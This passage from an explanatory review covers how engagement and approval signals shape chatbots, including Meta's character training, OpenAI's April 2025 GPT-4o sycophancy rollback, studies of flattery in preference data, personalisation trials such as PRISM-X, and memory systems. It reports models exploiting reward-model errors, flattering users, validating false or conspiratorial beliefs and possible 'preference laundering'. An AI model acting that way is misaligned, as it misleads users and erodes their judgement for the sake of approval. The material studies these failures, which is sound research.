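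Their reasons help explain the goodbyes in Han's experiment. Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. They also tend to press it after the final answer rather than after a clarifying question, so the prediction model favours wordy answers over questions. Cursor's Composer had the opposite incentive, because asking a question avoided penalties for bad code. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differs so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model can predict ratings from the use alone.

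The annotators' rankings didn't prevent over-optimisation either. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, an unusually high figure, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, depth was 2.9% lower and breadth almost unchanged. The characters had also started to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep this win rate below 65%, because a higher one suggests that the chatbot is exploiting errors in the reward model.

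The characters became better at following instructions during the project. The share of answers that violated a character's description fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and the score on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions, rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. But engagement training probably explains little of this improvement. In a separate exercise, annotators marked answers that broke character and rewrote them where necessary, and violations had already fallen to 7.5% before the public launch. On a broader set of tests covering all 15 versions, violations fell less, from about 27% to 16%. The general-purpose Llama model of the same size still scored slightly higher on IFEval, at 87.5%, and far higher on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, at 68.0% against 50.5%.

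Neither breadth nor depth measures whether people benefited. A user who is having fun and a lonely one who can't stop may produce identical figures, and the figures don't show whether time with a character replaced television or an evening with friends. A week is also too short to detect dependence that builds over months. The A/B tests are strong evidence that Meta can raise engagement by repeated training, but they don't show whether users would later endorse the extra use.

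### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see there was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

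OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and combined it with other changes, including some to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

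The company called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the new reward while keeping the other changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that a mix of changes involving user approval can produce a model that flatters users, but weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs ratings alone.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. In such tests the company looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so the test largely checked whether the model had learned to win approval, and a flattering model could pass. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released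 it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, the company promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. That last change may be difficult, as Han and colleagues found that slow signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts. Training on retention would also do little to reduce sycophancy if flattered users are more likely to come back.

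### Whether people reward flattery

An obvious explanation for the GPT-4o episode is that people like being told they are right, so training on their approval produces flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this idea at Meta on three public datasets of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open website asked their own questions and voted on the answers, which usually came from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

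The researchers count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim should be corrected, qualified or resisted. A language model judged whether each claim was valid, then scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In two checks, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched human judgements 92% and 93% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

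| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

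Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and the preference for agreement was often strong when the user was right. Preferring an answer that confirms a correct fact is different from wanting flattery. These results are evidence against the idea that people reward agreement regardless of the facts.

The troubling results come from Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most clearly on invalid moral claims. The overall gap there rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may choose what they personally like, while the design of Community Alignment may prompt people to think more about values. Because the datasets also contain different questions and answers, this explanation remains a guess.

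Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If the reward model credited agreement itself, training under a weak penalty could turn this small majority into near-constant agreement, as with the small majority for long answers. A better reward model would learn that people like agreement mainly when they are right, but it would need enough examples of users being wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking how often each kind of claim occurs in the data and rebalancing the data before training.

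Datasets in which people choose between answers may also understate the appeal of flattery in ordinary use, where users give a thumbs up or down to a single answer. Those users have no second answer that could show them what a flattering one left out.

### When the answer concerns the user's own conduct

Personal advice is a harder test than factual questions, because people have a stake in being right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that each writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

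In two experiments, 1,605 US participants imagined that they had written such a post, then read a reply that either defended or criticised them. Compared with those who read the criticism, participants who read the defence rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. They were also 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In a third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of the two positions. The effects were smaller but went in the same direction. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right (about one point on a seven-point scale) and were 10% less willing to make amends (about half a point). Willingness to make amends was self-reported, and the study didn't follow up on whether anyone apologised.

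Participants in all three experiments rated the agreeable answers about 9 to 15% higher. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use the agreeable chatbot again for similar questions. A company that optimised for quality ratings or return visits would therefore favour the version that made people less willing to apologise.

However, the comparison was extreme. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They included no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as approval. The live experiment also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so the critical chatbot probably criticised some of them unfairly, giving them good reason to rate it lower.

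The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had already judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants still rated the quality of replies defending them about 0.6 and 0.9 points higher out of seven. This is the clearest experimental evidence here that people can reward agreement they shouldn't get.

### Ratings before and after regret

Anthropic has data on how real users rate potentially harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude could disempower users by distorting their view of reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over their personal decisions and messages. Of 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle,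 where about 8% had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms.

Reality distortion was most often sycophantic validation. For example, Claude agreed with some users that technical glitches or chance encounters proved a conspiracy against them. The study also used Claude models as classifiers. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the ratings could still contain considerable error.

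To gauge users' opinions, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for all three kinds of harm and across subjects.

Ratings were lower when users recognised the harm. Some users sent a message that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. Approval of these conversations was well below average. But when users had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, approval stayed above average. Most of these users gave no sign of noticing the mistake.

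Sharma and colleagues can't show that disempowerment caused the high ratings. A user may have liked a well-written message without thinking about who should have written it, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The data do show that low ratings can't be relied on to reveal harm, especially harm that users can't see.

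A reward model doesn't have to reproduce users' ratings. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. One of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little when it had more to choose from, so the reward model didn't increase that share, as the raw ratings might suggest, or reduce it.

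Sharma and colleagues propose training on long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. For instance, a company could ask people about advice again after they have acted on it. This would identify users who regret sending a message, but not those who still believe a conspiracy theory.

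## Fitting a model to one person, compared with training on everyone

A single model trained on complaints, hearts and votes from many users can only learn what those users want on average, which may suit most of them or hardly any.

### When the average misleads

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users like short answers and choose the shorter of two answers nine times out of ten. The other 40% like long answers and choose the shorter one only one time in ten. Across all their choices, the short answer wins 58% of the time:

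0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. As with the WildChat users, training under a weak penalty would amplify this small gap, and the model would give short answers nearly every time, whoever is asking. If the company fitted a separate reward to each group, the gap would be 2.2 in both, favouring short answers in one group and long answers in the other.

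When everyone gets short answers, users receive the answer they would have chosen 58% of the time. When each group gets the kind of answer it prefers, this rises to 90%. People who like short answers stay at 90%, so the whole gain comes from the other users, who go from 10% to 90%.

In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a reward model fitted to pooled choices reproduces the overall vote, which is always further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's. In this example, the distance is 0.48 for the minority and 0.32 for the majority. If the majority grew to 80% of users, the overall vote would rise to 0.74 and the minority's distance from it to 0.64.

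The vote would also be 58% if every user chose the short answer 58% of the time. In that case nobody would strongly prefer either answer, and one model for everyone would do little harm. A company can tell the two situations apart only if it records who made each choice.

The system also has to work out which group each person belongs to. If it gets this wrong for one user in five, both groups receive the answer they prefer 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). That is a large improvement for people who like long answers, but a drop from 90% for the majority. At two errors in five, the overall figure is back to 58%. The benefit of personalisation therefore depends on how accurately the system can infer a person's preferences from the little data they provide.

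### Vectors, weights and written profiles

P-DPO, the method of Li, Zhou and colleagues, extends DPO with a small set of numbers for each user. A language model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. P-DPO puts a few extra vectors in front of the prompt that don't correspond to any word and differ from user to user. Training adjusts these vectors together with the weights shared by all users, so the same question can produce different answers for different people.

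For each choice in the training data, the method calculates the implied reward gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. It does this once with the user's own vectors and once with a generic set, then combines the results:

loss = −α ln σ(gap with the user's vectors) − (1 − α) ln σ(gap with the generic vectors)

σ turns a gap into a probability by the Bradley–Terry formula, and α sets how much the individual counts. For example, suppose α is 0.5 and a user from the minority above picks a long answer. If her own vectors imply a gap of 2.2 in favour of long answers, their term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The generic vectors favour short answers by 0.32, so their term is −ln 0.42, or 0.87, and the loss is 0.49. Her choice pushes the generic vectors towards long answers, but the majority's choices push them back, and they settle near the average. A new user gets the generic vectors, so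 the answers are roughly those that ordinary DPO would have produced.

People get their own vectors only if the training data includes their choices. Much of this research uses PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave about 68,000 ratings of chatbot answers, or some 46 each. Because this is little data per person, one version of P-DPO builds everyone's vectors by mixing a few shared sets of vectors, so for each person training only has to find the proportions of the mix.

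An early test shows that personal rewards can go wrong in the same way as pooled ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues simulated seven annotators who always chose the longer of two summaries and three who always chose the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. The researchers count this as a success because an empty summary is ideal for someone who always chooses the shorter one, but a real person who likes brevity would still want a summary with some content.

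Another approach personalises the reward rather than the model's input. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everybody judges answers on the same few qualities but gives them different weights:

reward for this user = weight 1 × quality 1 + weight 2 × quality 2 + …

Suppose answers are scored on two qualities, brevity and friendliness, and Ana's weights for them are 2 and −0.5. A brief, neutral answer that scores 1 for brevity and 0 for friendliness gets a reward of 2, while a friendly, rambling one that scores 0 and 1 gets −0.5. The gap of 2.5 implies that she would choose the brief answer 92% of the time. In practice, a network finds the qualities in many people's choices without anyone naming them beforehand, and about six were enough to capture most of the differences in PRISM.

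A new user answers only 10 to 20 questions, each a choice between two responses. The system picks the pairs it is least certain about, and 15 questions chosen this way are as informative as 40 chosen at random. It then estimates the user's weights without retraining anything. Finding the shared qualities is the hard part, because many people must judge the same pairs. Few datasets have this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues relied heavily on language models to simulate users.

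In a test of the method with 28 volunteers, each made 15 choices. The volunteers then preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study didn't compare these answers with ones adapted to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone would have liked.

Such short histories can also mislead. Among people with no preference about length, one in 32 on average will choose the shorter answer five times in a row by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing methods of this type for estimating each person's weights in isolation and treating the estimate as exact.

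The simplest method is to describe the user in the prompt. This requires no training, and new users can write a few sentences about themselves on the first day. They can also read and correct the description, which they can't do with a vector. But people can't always say what they like. When a language model judged answers on behalf of PRISM participants, answers based on the participants' own written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues reached 76.7% with five choices per person and 80.2% with ten.

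A company can start from a well-informed guess about users who provide neither choices nor a description. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on a thousand simulated people to learn what users tend to differ about, such as when they welcome an interruption. The assistant then used simple feedback to adapt to each real user on their device. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction and trust rose over several sessions.

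### The PRISM-X trial

Most of these results depend on a language model guessing what a person would prefer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked the people themselves. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries came back to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it.
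- The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The personal model had P-DPO training on those ratings, with ten vectors for each participant.
- The prompted model was Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions of the prompted model. Half the participants got the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the other half got a 70-billion-parameter one. Within each half, some descriptions contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. Others also included the participant's own instructions from 2023 and a GPT-4o summary of their old conversations.

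Each participant completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial issue and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw four models' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and stating the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

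| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Training on PRISM ratings clearly helped, but tailoring the model to each person added little. The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personal model's advantage in ratings. The remaining difference of 1.5 points out of 100 was statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054). In the rankings at the end of each round, the personal model beat the pooled one 51% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 53%).

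Kirk and colleagues had expected a larger difference, because training one model on people with conflicting preferences should make it serve each of them less well. They suggest that the pooled model may have adapted to individuals indirectly. People with similar tastes often ask similar questions, so a model can learn which style suits which question. If participants returned to the subjects they had discussed in 2023, the pooled model would already have been trained on what people like them preferred. Every participant had also contributed to the training data, so the trial can't show how well either model would serve people who hadn't.

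Adding a description of the user to the prompt made things worse. The small model's size was not to blame, since participants picked the 70-billion-parameter version even less often in the opening round. The two kinds of description did about equally badly in that round. After full conversations, however, the version with demographic details had an average rating of 52, while the version with the summary averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. Someone's age and job seem to have been little help to the model in working out how to answer, and may have made it more likely to guess.

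### What the participants rewarded

Length explains part of these results. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' extra 49 characters alone would multiply their odds against the generic model by about 1.25. The observed factors were 1.46 for the personal model and 1.31 for the pooled one. The prompted model's answers were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which predicts a factor of 0.82, close to the observed 0.80.

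All four models had instructions to write around 50 words, or roughly 300 characters. The fine-tuned models beat the prompted model partly because they exceeded this length, while the prompted model wrote less than it could have. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personal model kept a significant advantage over the generic one on every measure, while the pooled model's advantage shrank further. This is the best sign in the trial that the personal vectors captured something real.

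Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on ten-point scales. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which includes acting as a friend rather than a tool and claiming to share the user's experiences. They also scored 0.46 points higher for specificity, meaning they offered fewer platitudes.

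Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more specificity, sycophancy or relationship-seeking, even after adjustment for length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. If these associations are causal, fine-tuning raised ratings by about 2.2 points through specificity, 1.1 through sycophancy and 0.7 through relationship-seeking. Most of this improvement would then be of a kind that users would probably endorse on reflection, but a substantial part would not.

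Personal data added little to the flattery. In an analysis of successive turns, the personal model scored only 0.08 points higher for sycophancy than the pooled one. Flattery also built up on both sides of the conversation. When a participant became one point more sycophantic towards a fine-tuned model, its next answer scored 0.15 points higher, and users became slightly more sycophantic after a more sycophantic answer. Pooled ratings were evidently enough to start this, though a few minutes of chat can't show whether it harms anyone.

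### Which methods people accept

After the trial, participants rated six ways of personalising a chatbot on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. Kirk and colleagues call a method active when users deliberately provide the information and passive when the system infers or collects it.

| Source of information | Type | Average acceptability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by the user | Active | 76 |
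| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographic facts | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements, by camera | Passive | 36 |

The ratings for chat history matter because memory features rely on it. Participants rated it nearly as useful as written instructions (71 compared with 77), but much lower for leaving them in control (58 compared with 74).

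These opinions are about one-sentence descriptions and come from people who had just spent an hour on a study of personalisation. They also don't match performance very well. The prompted model with the richer description used participants' own instructions, the source they rated most acceptable, but did no better than a model given no information about them.

### A much larger predicted gain

In November 2026 the economists Fradkin, Si and Zervas reached a far more favourable estimate in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They analysed about 115,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and built a statistical model of how voters choose. The model used the accuracy of each answer (as judged by a language model), thirteen features of its style, the language model that wrote it and the kind of prompt. Most votes can't be linked to a particular person, so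 they estimated how widely tastes vary across voters rather than what any one voter likes.

Voters cared most about accuracy. An answer scoring 7 out of 10 for accuracy would beat an otherwise identical one scoring 3 in 73% of votes. Tastes in style varied widely. A table made an answer slightly more popular overall, but 42% of users preferred answers without one, and 46% disliked emojis. Length was less divisive, with only 9% preferring shorter answers when everything else was equal. By contrast, Jin and colleagues inferred from chat histories that 36% of WildChat users wanted concise answers. People may ask for brevity mainly when an answer contains things they don't need.

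Fradkin and colleagues then created 1,000 simulated users with tastes drawn from these estimates. They collected answers to 4,916 prompts from ten chatbots and tested systems for choosing the best answer. The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular of the ten on average. A system that used only the prompt and the answers picked one that users would prefer to Gemini's 54% of the time. A system that also used the user's tastes did so 65% of the time, and its picks beat the first system's 62% of the time.

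These figures assume that the system knows a user's tastes exactly and can read ten finished answers before choosing. On held-out prompts, the predicted win rates against Gemini fell as the researchers made the conditions more realistic:

| What the system knows | Chooses among ten finished answers | Chooses a chatbot before it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 53% | 50% |
| The prompt and 40 past choices by the user | 60% | 54% |
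| The prompt and the user's exact tastes | 65% | 56% |

Forty choices are enough to learn a good deal about the person who made them. But generating ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation, and without them the gain from personalising is small. This is partly because the variation among a chatbot's answers to the same prompt is about as large as the differences the system is trying to predict.

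A simpler alternative worked better. The researchers turned the strongest preferences of each of 100 simulated users into at most four plain instructions, such as to be concise or to use tables, and added these to Gemini's prompt. The resulting answers were predicted to beat ordinary ones 68% of the time for the intended user, but only 49% of the time for the average user. Adding a few lines of text therefore appeared to be the best way of personalising a single model here, although it had made the prompted model in PRISM-X less popular.

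### Why the two studies disagree

The studies answer different questions. Kirk and colleagues measured what people chose when they used a personalised model, while Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes and predicted what people would choose if their tastes were known. The closest comparison is the personal model's 51% against the pooled model with the 62% for knowing the user as well as the prompt.

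Much of this difference comes from the simulation's exact knowledge and its choice among ten answers. The personal model in PRISM-X had to learn from around 46 ratings per person that were nearly two years old, and it wrote one answer at a time. Under the most similar conditions, the simulation predicted a 54% win rate against Gemini. Although that comparison isn't with a model trained on pooled choices, it suggests that the studies disagree less than their headline results imply.

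The length of the answers probably matters too. Arena answers average 800 tokens and often include lists, bold text and tables, which some users like and others don't. PRISM-X answers were 50 words long, too short for a table, so participants had little chance to show a taste for formatting. Fitting a model to that taste was therefore unlikely to help much.

The simulation also assumes that people's tastes are stable. Few of the votes are linked to a person, so Fradkin and colleagues can't distinguish a user who always dislikes emojis from one who disliked them that afternoon. If some of the variation is only passing mood, learning from someone's history will help less than predicted. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the instructions they had written in 2023 still represented them, which is some reassurance. But these were general statements about matters such as honesty and tone,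 and nearly half the participants edited them when they had the chance.

The results on prompting differ mostly because the prompts contained different information. One profile in PRISM-X described a retired man of 55 to 64 with a vocational education who valued teamwork. The model had to infer what this implied about an answer on, say, immigration, whereas the instructions in the simulation named the desired feature directly. Another difference is that the simulation prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than either Llama, and Kirk and colleagues themselves expect prompting to work better with leading models.

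Profiles may also have repeated what people believe about themselves rather than what they choose. According to his profile, the retired man favoured concise answers, but participants in general picked the longer ones. Instructions based on estimated tastes avoid this problem, but they make the test partly circular. The researchers used the same simulated user's tastes to write each instruction and to score the result, so any model that follows instructions should do well. Links alone accounted for 42% of the gain, and a link earned credit even if it led nowhere. If links earn no credit, the win rate falls from 68% to 61%.

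PRISM-X is therefore the better guide to what individual data adds today in short conversations with a small model. The simulation results make it plausible that explicit style instructions would add more, especially for long answers, but no one has tested this with the people whose preferences were simulated. Such a test should also give some participants another person's instructions, to separate the benefit of tailoring from that of better formatting.

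### Should models learn individual preferences?

Gârbacea argues on principle that models should be fitted to individuals. One argument starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, which use continuous scores. She takes from it only that no way of averaging preferences is neutral, so a company that trains on pooled preferences has already decided whom to favour.

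The losses can also add up, because one person may be in the minority on formality, detail and tone. If each divides users 60 to 40 independently, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea argues that personalisation would help the rest without making anyone worse off. That is true when the system judges people's preferences correctly, but when it misjudges people in the majority, it leaves them worse off, as in the example of short and long answers.

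The paper answers the objection that most users already seem satisfied by arguing that they have never seen a model fitted to them. In PRISM-X, participants compared a personal and a pooled model side by side, and on average the difference was small. This weakens the practical case for personal models but doesn't rule it out, since a small average can hide a few people who benefited greatly. Who is in the pool also matters, because PRISM drew on participants from 75 countries, and a model trained on a narrower group might serve outsiders much worse.

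A more serious objection is that a model which knows a person's values, biases and emotional weak points can choose the argument most likely to work on that person. Gârbacea accepts this and adds a subtler danger, "preference laundering", in which a system slowly shifts what users want towards what suits its owner while appearing to serve the users. Gârbacea still defends personalisation, arguing that averaging also manipulates people by making them more alike, that refusing to personalise is sure to have drawbacks while the risks of personalising are manageable, and that companies can limit what a model may adapt.

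The comparison with averaging doesn't answer the objection. Pooled training may well make people's opinions more uniform, and Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. But although this influence is real, giving Ana an answer designed for the average user doesn't deceive her or exploit her worries about her son. Even if averaging were a form of manipulation, a more precise form could still be worse. The drawbacks of refusing to personalise are also less certain than the paper suggests, given how well the pooled model did in PRISM-X.

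Gârbacea's proposal for limits, bounded personalisation, is more substantial. Models could freely adapt style, tone, length and level of expertise. They would need safeguards, such as transparency and user control, before adapting to someone's values or to emotionally charged situations. Factual accuracy and protection from harm would be the same for everybody. Under these rules, a chatbot could not tell Ana that limescale is dangerous just because she is inclined to believe it.

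They would do less about manipulation that works through tone. Flattery and friendliness are matters of style, which the proposal treats as clearly appropriate to personalise. Yet in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an agreeable reply left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. A model can also manipulate a particular user by mentioning only the true facts that worry them. Giving users control helps only if they notice the problem, and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that they often don't. Gârbacea therefore also proposes audits, exposure to differing views and tests that try to provoke harmful adaptations. These proposals are sensible, but the paper offers no evidence that they work.

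A better defence is that useful personalisation may not require the most dangerous information. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, nearly all the benefit of instructions came from links, emojis, tables and length. A note that Ana likes tables would do little to help someone sell her a kettle. She could also read, correct or write the note herself, and PRISM-X participants found written instructions the most acceptable method. But the simulation considered only style, accuracy and the choice of model, so it can't show how much worse a chatbot's answers would be if it ignored a user's health, beliefs or circumstances.

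## What memory and profiles do to answers and to users

A saved preference for short answers is harmless, but a chatbot's memory can draw on far more than style preferences. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved notes, the user's own instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The effect on an answer depends on which details the software selects and how the model uses them.

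### From stored details to an answer

Each time Ana sends a message, the software assembles one long text for the model, usually containing the company's standing instructions, information about Ana, the conversation so far and her new message. A memory therefore acts like an extra paragraph in her message, except that she didn't write it and may not know it is there.

Companies give their models information about users in different ways. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described the first version of ChatGPT's memory, in which the model could use a tool called "bio" to write notes that then appeared in the context of later conversations. OpenAI found that these notes went out of date, so in April 2025 it introduced the first version of its background summaries. ChatGPT now looks for relevant details when they seem likely to improve an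 answer, rather than always searching the whole history. In 2025 Claude had tools for searching past chats, and Willison liked being able to see each search. ChatGPT can list the sources it used below an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

Many memory systems select notes by similarity. They convert the notes and the new message into vectors, then fetch the notes whose vectors are closest to the message's. In an invented example, Ana asks how to poach an egg, and the system gives a similarity of 0.35 to a note that she descaled her kettle, 0.20 to her preference for short answers and 0.10 to her worry about her son's health. If the system always fetches three notes, the model receives all of them, however weak the match. A minimum score of 0.30 would keep out the note about her son, but also the one about short answers, which is the only one that should affect the reply.

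Once a note is in the context, it can change the probability of every word in the answer. For example, the note about Ana's sick son makes the model more likely to add a warning about runny yolks to a recipe for poached eggs, whether or not he will be eating the egg.

In 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a sign he hadn't requested, reading "Half Moon Bay". Part of ChatGPT's explanation was that he had mentioned being there before. A model's account of its own behaviour isn't always reliable, but such a specific place name is unlikely to be a coincidence.

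Memory is most useful when the user would otherwise have to repeat something. A vegetarian can mention her diet once, and OpenAI expects ChatGPT to respect it from then on. When she later asks for a restaurant, ChatGPT can add her diet and location to the web search, so memory improves the search results before the model starts writing.

Outdated details in a chatbot's memory can hurt users. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes asking ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it had stored. The portrait included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. OpenAI's 2026 memory redesign is meant to keep memories current, for example by recognising that a party planned for next Saturday will eventually be in the past. A divorce is harder to handle because a note that someone is married doesn't include the date it will become outdated.

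### Memory in unrelated answers

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models avoid using personal details unnecessarily. It paired long conversation histories from 20 people with 1,700 questions. Some questions were unrelated to the person, while others contained a false claim connected to the person's interests. The study combined six models with four memory systems, and all 24 combinations scored 26% to 61% worse than the same model without memory.

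The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The last column comes from LoCoMo, a separate test of whether a system can answer questions about past conversations. RAG is a simple system that retrieves passages, and the other three organise memories in more elaborate ways.

| Memory system | Keeps personal details out of unrelated answers | Resists false claims | Recalls past conversations |
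|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.0 | – |
| RAG | 77.6 | 38.6 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.8 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 39.2 | 77.9 |

A model without memory has no personal details to insert, so its near-perfect score in the first column means little. The second column is more worrying, because a model can accept a false claim with or without memory, and all four systems roughly halved GPT-4o-mini's resistance to such claims. Better recall doesn't explain the drop, since Mem0 recalled almost nothing in this test and still lowered resistance.

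Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems fetched many entries even for unrelated questions. The models then gave each token of memory, on average, more than twice as much attention as each token of the user's question. Attention is the numerical weight that the network places on earlier text, and it is only a rough guide to how much that text influences the answer. Filtering and compressing the memories helped somewhat, but often worsened personalisation where it was wanted.

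### More agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak general preference for agreement in human ratings, but saw a clearer effect when they gave models a user profile. They wrote 3,298 messages, each suited to one of 953 invented people, to tempt a model into agreeing when it should correct or question the user. They sent these messages to 14 models on their own, after a one-paragraph profile, or after a conversation of about 32,000 tokens.

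| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the matching person | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then that person's conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | little change |
| Technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

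The matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement from roughly 22% of cases, without any added text, to about 29%. Every model became more agreeable, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was almost the same for medium-stakes and high-stakes claims.

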